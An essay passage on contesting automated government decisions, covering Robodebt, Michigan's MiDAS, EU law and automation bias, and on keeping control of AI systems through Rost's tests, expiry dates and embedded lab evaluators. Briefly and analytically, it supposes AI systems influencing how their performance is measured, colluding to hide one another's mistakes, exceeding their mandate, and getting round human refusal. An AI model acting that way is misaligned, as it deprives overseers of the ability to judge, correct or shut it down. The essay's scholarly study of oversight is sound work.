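Others could already get a prescription without an in-person visit. Twentyeight Health offers online acne treatment from human clinicians in Utah. Nurx's *Acne Treatment Online* describes a similar service, in which a clinician reviews a form and photographs sent in by the patient, and someone checks in after about ten weeks. Nolla's patients check in every week. For people who would otherwise have used such a service, the AI replaces a clinician who would also have judged their skin from photographs.

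Patients didn't control the rules when humans provided their care either. The University of Utah Health Plans' *Prior Authorization Request Form Acne Vulgaris and Rosacea* asks for evidence that a patient with acne has tried four categories of treatment without success. A patient whose doctor wanted to skip one category faced a rule that neither had written.

Compared with this, Nolla's patients lose little influence. They had hardly any say in the rules before, they keep their old options, and they gain an easy new one. They lose the chance to talk to a clinician before the first decision only if they don't ask for one. The pilot cedes decisions but includes an override, which looks real for now.

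However, a single pilot can't show whether people are gradually losing influence. Suppose Utah approves forty pilots over the next twenty years, and each takes over 2 per cent of the work that clinicians did in 2026. Each might compare well with the care available just before it began, but by the end clinicians would be doing only a fifth of their old work, and a patient who wanted a human might wait a year. The state would see this only if it kept its 2026 figures and compared every later pilot with those as well.

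## How people can contest a single automated decision

A woman whose benefit stops on Monday needs a way to challenge that one decision. Comparing each new system with the figures for 2026 won't help her. According to Pettit, officials can have discretion without dominating her if four conditions are met: she can contest their decisions and get abuses punished, she has good reason to trust them, citizens have equal influence over the laws she lives under, and those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept.

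A claimant who loses under these conditions can put it down to tough luck. Pettit doesn't think votes alone are enough, because a majority can use them to dominate everyone else. A town might fairly elect a council that treats divorced people badly, and a divorced claimant would then need somewhere to take her complaint.

The two conditions about the law concern how people make it, so no appeal can satisfy them. But the other two depend heavily on appeals, since people have little reason to trust an office that nobody can correct. For an appeal to be of any use to the claimant:

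- She has to hear about the decision in time to respond.
- She has to get reasons she can understand, including the facts and the rule behind the decision, or she can't point out the mistake.
- Somebody outside the office that made the decision has to be able to reverse it.
- She has to be able to afford the appeal, which takes time and evidence as well as money.
- She has to keep her benefit until somebody has heard her case.

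American courts have required much of this even when little was at stake. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) cites *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a school must tell pupils the charge and hear their side before suspending them for ten days or less. The chapter argues that any serious dispute with the state calls for a chance to explain one's case, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal. It doesn't list timing separately, but in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because people might otherwise have nothing to live on while they waited.

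Claimants in Australia and Michigan had a right of appeal throughout the two scandals below, and it did most of them no good.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, she owed the government money unless she could explain why.

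Suppose a waiter earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his earnings come to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so he seems to have hidden that amount every time he claimed. If the benefit was 600 dollars a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system would calculate that he should have received only 100 a fortnight and bill him for 6,500 dollars, although he owed nothing.

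The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in this way from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It had reason to expect mistakes. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of a later royal commission, when officials tried out averaging in 2014, just over 95 per cent of the debts they calculated differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some of those people may still have owed a different sum, but the government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any debt that relied on averaging alone.

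Recipients could appeal to an authorised review officer within the agency and then to two levels of an independent tribunal, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful. The person who brought that case got everything an appeal can provide, but the scheme ran for another two years and eight months.

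One reason is that the ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose such cases one at a time and keep sending out bills. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. The department could have appealed to the second level but didn't. Its head of appeals later accepted that this amounted to admitting the ruling was right, yet she hadn't looked into what it meant for everyone else's debts. The Attorney-General's Department notes that the tribunal overturned several other debts based on averaging in 2016 and 2017.

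Most people never got that far. They had to disprove the debt themselves, so the waiter might have had to find old payslips from a restaurant that had closed. The Federal Court of Australia observed in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many recipients were vulnerable people, poorly equipped to understand or challenge the debts. Meanwhile, the government could take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

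Officials also deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. When his office asked in 2017 whether the scheme was legal, the social services department concealed critical information and wrongly assured him that it was. Ministers and officials then used his report to defend the scheme. The royal commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

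The scheme ended after cases reached the Federal Court and the government's own lawyers advised that it had no arguable defence to one of them. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. A class action began the same day and led to a settlement of $112 million in 2021. After the royal commission uncovered thousands of documents, the court approved another settlement of up to $548.5 million in June 2026, which includes relatives of people whose deaths a Robodebt had contributed to. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

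The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the system works, and that no debt be recovered during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level rulings and that the agency bring them to senior officials' attention. These last two measures would help most with the problem Carney's ruling faced, because they turn a successful appeal into a challenge to the rule itself. The Australian *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* extends the lesson to every agency whose decisions the tribunal can review.

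Pettit also wants abuses punished, but compensation doesn't punish those responsible, because taxpayers pay it. In a sealed chapter of its report, the commission did refer some people for further investigation.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Its mistake was much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread these evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked only in January could seem to have worked in March as well. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in one large batch of cases to this averaging. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent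 Error Rate* adds that MiDAS had trouble importing data, so it often accused people on incomplete information.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS told people that they owed money, but it also determined that they had committed fraud. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* reports that the state billed people for about five times the original benefits. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, said that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and that it treated a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud.

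The usual figure for its error rate is 93 per cent, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) makes clear that this comes from a review of only some of the cases. The state later checked every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

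| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

So about 44,000 of these findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong. The agency says that in most of these cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction is real, and someone who made an honest mistake should have faced a much smaller bill.

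People had appealed in only 4,955 other cases. Even if they had won every time, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the most likely reason. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, so they couldn't appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency also needed to explain better why it was accusing them.

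Michigan's agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Most of those affected in Michigan never appealed, so publishing rulings would have done little for them, although in Australia a successful appeal changed nothing for other people. A rule against treating a failure to respond as proof of fraud would have protected many of the people in Michigan without an appeal.

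### What European law grants

The European Union gives people more explicit rights. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't specify them. Benefits agencies will usually rely on a law, so a claimant's protection depends a lot on what her own parliament wrote.

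The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the credit-checking company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the credit-checking company says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

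An explanation of this kind would have quickly exposed Robodebt's error. The waiter would have learned that he'd have owed nothing if the system had used his actual pay for each fortnight, and he could have objected that it should have. But he would still have needed someone with the authority to accept his objection.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. An agency must assign people with the training and authority to oversee such a system, and those people must be able to override its output or stop it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

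| Provision | What it grants | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions, with a right to a human in some cases | In force since May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of such decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people who can override a high-risk system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems that decide benefits |
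| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not itself postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those are |

Article 86 would help someone whose caseworker made the final decision on an AI system's advice, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. Until the definitions apply, however, an agency could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the article to cover.

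Even after 2027, the AI Act may not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26 is of that sort. But the GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data however simple the program is.

### Do human reviewers just approve what the machine says?

Much of this law relies on a person reviewing the decision. An agency might therefore escape Article 22 by having someone approve everything the system proposes. The Court of Justice made this harder in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. But a court can apply this only if it finds out how the lender's staff actually use the score.

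Human reviewers may work very fast. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to consider a medical case. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system.

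Careful reviewers make mistakes too. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Experience reduces such mistakes but doesn't prevent them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified only 20 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

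*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, that found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. This is somewhat encouraging, but people can also defer too much to human experts.

Michigan's figures come from real decisions with serious consequences. The findings that an investigator had handled were wrong less often than those the computer had made alone, perhaps because the investigators caught many of the mistakes or because the agency had sent them the stronger cases. Even so, nearly half of the findings that remained after an investigator had been involved were wrong.

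However, people also carried out the review that uncovered this. They worked for the same agency, but it had now told them to look for mistakes, and members of Congress and the state legislature were watching. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency also reports that judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of all the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016. It explains that hearings often reveal facts it didn't have.

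That explanation limits the objection, because a reviewer who sees only the file the computer saw has little to go on except its answer. At a hearing, the waiter can say that he lost his job in June and produce the letter. So the evidence is strong that adding a human reviewer is not enough, but it is a much weaker argument against a proper hearing. Agencies could also make reviewers more useful by having them reach their own conclusions before they see the system's.

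### Should appeals go to a machine as well?

If the reviewer does think for himself, a claimant whom automation freed from a caseworker's whims may now depend on the reviewer's. This is why Sparks and Jayaram consider automating appeals too.

The best argument for letting AI systems handle appeals is speed. If every Robodebt recipient had appealed and each appeal had taken two hours, handling them all would have taken over 500 people working full-time for a year. Most appeals about income averaging came down to checking payslips and redoing a sum, which AI systems can now do in seconds. A claimant with a quick, free appeal might get her money back before the rent was due.

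But a second system that applied the same rule to the same records would repeat the mistake. To catch it, the system would have to accept new evidence and be able to conclude that the rule was unlawful. An AI system might be capable of that, but the department would have had strong reasons not to build one and, if it did, to change its instructions after the first few rulings. It couldn't instruct Carney, because he didn't work for it. A tribunal or court would therefore have to control any automated appeal, and somebody there would have to answer for the system's mistakes.

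Sparks and Jayaram's account of the rule of law also gives a reason for caution. They adopt the political theorist Paul Gowder's idea that officials must apply rules reliably, without irrelevant distinctions, and publicly. Applying rules publicly means that people get a reasonable explanation and can argue about whether a rule fits their case. Sparks and Jayaram explain how automation helps with the first two requirements, but they say little about how it would help anyone to argue. A system that accepted only payslips as evidence would not help a woman whose employer had reported wages it never paid her.

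A tribunal member's discretion also isn't much like a caseworker's. He can't choose whom to investigate, and he hears only the people who come to him. If he has to publish his reasons and a higher court can overrule him, flattering him won't help a claimant much. Some discretion remains, since two members may see the same facts differently, and a claimant assigned to the harsher one has reason to complain. She is still better off than someone with no appeal, provided the tribunal can't increase her debt because she complained.

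An agency could combine automated and human review. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and an independent AI system finds that 600 of them are clearly right. The system could cancel those debts the same day and send the other 400 appeals to the tribunal, where a person would hear them before anyone collected any money. Nobody would lose an appeal without a hearing, and the tribunal would hear fewer than half the cases. The system might cancel some debts that people owed, but an official could check a sample of the cancellations. This seems better than automating every appeal or none.

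Governments might instead pay people to give up their appeals. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month for letting a machine-learning program search their social media accounts for signs that they are fit to work, and for accepting its decision without appeal. The chapter argues that courts should refuse to enforce such bargains because they take away the claimant's chance to put her case to another person. A libertarian may disagree and see the offer as one more option, which anyone is free to refuse.

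Pettit's theory supports the chapter's conclusion, because a claimant who signs is subject to a power she can't contest, even if she signed freely. The bargain also affects people who turn it down, because if most claimants took the money, few would be left to bring the appeals that reveal a bad rule. Carney, for example, could rule against averaging only because somebody had appealed.

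## How people can keep control over the system as a whole

An appeal can show that a decision broke a rule, or even that a rule broke the law, but it usually can't change a system's purpose. Terry Carney could rule that averaging was unlawful, but no tribunal could have told the Australian government to care less about recovering overpayments and more about paying people what it owed them.

Suppose Lena loses her job, and an AI system at the employment office decides what she must do to keep her benefit. The office has set it to minimise the days people spend on benefits, so it sends her to the first job it finds, packing boxes at night. Over three years the system gets her facts wrong four times, and she wins all four appeals. It still steers her towards whatever job is open soonest, because its objective hasn't changed. If the office had told it to maximise what people earn five years later,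 it might have paid for her to train as a nurse. Lena had no say in the objective, and she can't win an appeal against a decision that applies the rules correctly.

### Five powers beyond appeal

To share control of a system like this one, as Pettit requires, citizens need at least five further powers: to set and change its objective, limit what it decides, take away its authority, switch to a rival system, and manage without any such system. Lena can't hold these powers alone, but she can share them with other voters. A law could grant all five and she might still be unable to use any of them.

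Setting an AI system's objective gives people real control only if the objective is specific enough that changing it visibly changes the system's decisions. A legislature that tells a system to promote welfare leaves the system to decide what welfare is. But if legislators told the employment system to value later earnings, they might expect 3,000 more people a year to go on training courses, and somebody outside the office could check whether they did.

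Someone outside a system has to enforce the limits on its mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives an example from the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something countries should handle themselves. If parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it may go ahead anyway. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support in the EU's Council, where governments vote, and not because it accepted the objection.

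To take away an AI system's authority, people must be able to switch it off as well as repeal a law, and the system must not be able to stop them. Rost adds that identifiable human institutions must hold this power and be capable of using it. If a committee can dismiss an AI system only by proving its economic forecasts wrong, and nobody on the committee can make a forecast, the committee can't dismiss the system.

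A rival system helps only if people can switch to it and it does something different. Hamilton points out that Google collects data through email and document storage, so anyone who wants to avoid advertisements based on that data would almost have to stop using the internet, even for work. Competing employment systems wouldn't help Lena much either if they all minimised days on benefits. Competition might make them treat her better, as it does with employers, but they would still send her to the warehouse.

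The power to manage without any system supports the other four. If the office couldn't pay anybody on Friday without its AI system, legislators would probably put up with the system even if they disliked how it worked. People have to be able to do the work well enough that switching the system off is a realistic choice, even if they don't do it as well as the system does.

### Rost's six tests

Even people with all five powers might be unable to use them on a system far more capable than they are. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. To test this, he draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, and judges a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them.

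Rost applies each requirement to an existing institution, then all six to an imaginary superintelligence. A constitution confines the superintelligence to a particular field, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Human institutions keep authority over everything else, can suspend or dissolve it, and must periodically reauthorise it. He also assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job.

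| Requirement | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can its authority be justified to citizens in terms they can follow? | An algorithm that advises judges on sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, question it and penalise it? | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
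| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
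| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Central banks show how people can hold experts to account. Many democracies keep politicians from setting interest rates, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. But a central bank publishes minutes, its leaders must answer legislators' questions, and elected officials choose who leads it next. With economists on their staff, legislators can tell whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. Each check can work even when another fails. If a governor explains his decisions badly, legislators can still question him, and if he evades their questions, the government can still replace him.

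Rost thinks a superintelligence would make all these checks fail together. Suppose one runs the central bank, and inflation reaches 6 per cent when the target is 2. It publishes reasoning that no economist can follow. It testifies that inflation would otherwise have reached 12 per cent, and nobody can tell whether this is true. Legislators can replace it, but they don't know whether it has done its job badly.

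He finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to judge a ruler for themselves. They need to understand its reasons to judge whether its power is legitimate, evaluate its performance to hold it to account, and recognise arbitrary interference to contest it. A modest capability gap makes this harder, but a wide enough one makes it impossible, and people then lose all three protections at once.

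### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

How bad this is depends on why people can't follow the system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Outsiders couldn't see how COMPAS worked because its developer claimed the method was a trade secret. Rost calls this opacity, and in principle disclosure or better tools for looking inside AI models could fix it.

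Rost uses "incomprehensibility" only for reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they could inspect every step. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it because a person wrote it. A superintelligence's reasoning might be beyond even the most diligent reader. Rost expects this to be normal, because a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth having.

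That doesn't quite follow, since people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Planners might be unable to follow the reasoning behind a timetable for 3,000 trains, but a patient person can confirm that no two trains need the same platform at the same time. Checking helps less when people disagree about what makes an answer good, as they do about benefits, or when harm takes decades to appear. Rost himself suggests confining such a system to fields where people can judge the results. He also accepts that his verdict on legitimacy would change substantially if opacity turned out to be the only problem.

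People might instead judge a system by its record. Rost takes this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought an authority could be legitimate if following it helped people do what they already had reason to do. Rost considers this the most promising way for AI to gain legitimacy. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also anticipate how people would measure its performance and influence those measurements.

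Non-domination may need less understanding than Rost suggests. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation, and the surgeon then has to stop. Her control comes from this power to refuse, though she would use it better if she knew more about surgery. People who could dismiss an AI system without understanding it would similarly have to choose between trusting it blindly and rejecting it blindly. That is a bad position, but they wouldn't have a master unless the system could get round their refusal, which is what Sparrow expects of a superintelligence.

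### Is the result built into the test?

Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. His requirements come largely from democratic and republican theory, in which rulers should give reasons citizens can follow and contest. He then applies them to a ruler whose thinking, by definition, far exceeds that of any citizen, so the ruler's failure to meet them is unsurprising.

He replies that a rigged test would fail every institution, whereas his gives mixed results. For example, central banks largely meet the accountability requirement, while emergency powers strain the corrigibility requirement. This reply is weak, because a rule that rulers must make speeches would also give mixed results for human rulers, and it would still exclude a silent ruler by definition.

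His other reply is better. He admits that the test relies on democratic commitments and asks whether each failure reveals a problem with the imaginary ruler or a limitation of the theory. For non-domination, he thinks the failure is partly a limitation of the theory, because Pettit never had to say what contesting power means when the ruler is far more capable than everyone else.

Rost also has an argument that doesn't rely on those commitments. Someone who cares only about results still has to find out what the results are. If only the superintelligence can tell whether the official measures capture what people value, even this person has to rely on its own report of its success. That is a serious problem for Calvin, who defends the Machines by pointing to their results.

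### Control, or a choice of masters?

Rost tests a single system, but he suggests that several systems with different objectives, each checking the others, might be more resilient and less able to dominate people. Suppose one system drafts a country's budget and two others look for serious faults in it. If each checker misses one fault in five, one in 25 gets past both, as long as their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the checkers are copies of one model.

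AI systems can check one another well without giving people control. If the three systems settle disagreements by majority vote, Lena is subject to three systems instead of one, and her only protection is that they hinder one another. But if they have to bring their disagreements to a legislature to decide, the competing systems can reveal faults that legislators would never have found alone. This works only while the systems gain more from exposing one another's mistakes than from cooperating to hide them.

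Ancient Rome also used expiry dates. In an emergency, it could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks such limits worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. These conditions did not last, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

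An AI system's mandate could also grow before it expired. Legislators who were pleased with its work in one field might keep adding others, each by a democratic vote. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and be so useful that legislators approved this afterwards. Problems in one field also spill over into others. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: constitutional limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries.

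An expiry date lets people end the mandate by declining to renew it, without having to prove anything. But a legislature will renew whatever it can't do without, so the expiry date may not give people real control unless they also practice working without the system. Suppose the employment system serves ten districts, and every year one of them, chosen by lot, runs without it for three months. Staff would keep their skills, and legislators would have something to compare the system's results with.

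Citizens could also have their own AI advisers. Hamilton quotes Pettit's three ways of reducing domination, one of which is to give powerless people new resources. Lena's adviser might read all 900 pages of the employment system's rules overnight and tell her that the system's objective works against people who need training. It might then find 4,000 others in her position and help them draft a bill. This would narrow the capability gap that worries Rost.

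But Lena would then depend on her adviser. If it misrepresented her options, it would be interfering with her choices, and she might never notice. She is safer if she can easily change advisers, compare several, and test them on subjects she knows well. If two companies supplied everybody's advisers, they might have more influence over elections than any newspaper owner ever had. Even an honest adviser would only help people understand the system, and legislators could learn exactly what is wrong with it but no longer be able to change it.

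Preserving human skill would help people keep control over the system as a whole. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes that institutions working on long-term problems have budgets that only a supermajority can change, and that people deliberate about the most important decisions themselves, even if this is slower. In the paper's simulation, institutions irreversibly lose the capacity to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years. Ways of contesting decisions, together with a guaranteed minimum of attention to important problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. The dates mean little because they come from the paper's own assumptions, not from any real institution. The underlying reasoning, that audits and appeals need experts and so get weaker as expertise disappears, is more convincing.

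An organization can preserve a skill without keeping everyone who has it. Suppose a benefits office that once had 300 caseworkers keeps 30. If it had to switch off its AI system, they could decide only a tenth of the claims, and the office might have to pay the other claimants a flat amount for a while. But if each caseworker could train three more in six months, there would be 120 after six months and 480 after a year. If the office had kept none, it would have nobody to do the training. Skilled officials can also dominate people, so the public would still have to control the caseworkers.

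### Who can contest the developers

The employment office may choose its system's objective, but the company that developed the underlying model decides how to train it and when to replace it. Claimants can't see what the company has done, and the office probably can't either.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)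 reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These redactions can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR used its right to tell readers about these redactions.

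On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly disagreed with the company about whether its July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had, though it accepted that the catastrophic risk from them was low. So evaluators can contradict the company, but readers often have to take the evaluators' word for the reasons.

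OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant their requests for further access, and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

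Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits they worked under. Under their terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the Apollo staff can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

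OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the four assessors seem to be free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

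A republican would see that last fact as a weakness. Assessors who are there because a company allows it are a little like the worker whose employer lets everyone speak freely at election time. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's later criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of its independence, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. By contrast, a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, and a regulator can order the bank to change what it does.

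A law can supply some of that authority. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. A developer can't cancel an audit that the law requires, but somebody still has to decide what auditors check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks standards can't develop while outsiders have to rely on judgements they can't examine. If she is right, redactions that protect a company's secrets today could make the 2028 audits less useful.

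Microsoft proposes to make its models accept human control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports on a draft, published in September, that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

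If training can make models behave like this, it will be much easier to take authority away from them. But the code doesn't specify which people are in control. An obedient employment system would follow the office's orders more reliably, whatever Lena thought of them. Lena also has no power to rewrite the code, which Microsoft can change whenever it likes.

Voters in Illinois can press their legislators to strengthen the audits, but people in other countries who use the same models can't. Hamilton concludes that people need supranational institutions like the EU to hold such companies to account. These institutions would have more power over the companies, but each citizen would have less influence over the institutions than over her own government. The Commission could have ignored even the national parliaments that objected in 2012. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting each country's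 legislature suspend a system within its borders, so that people could refuse it at home without first persuading the rest of the world.
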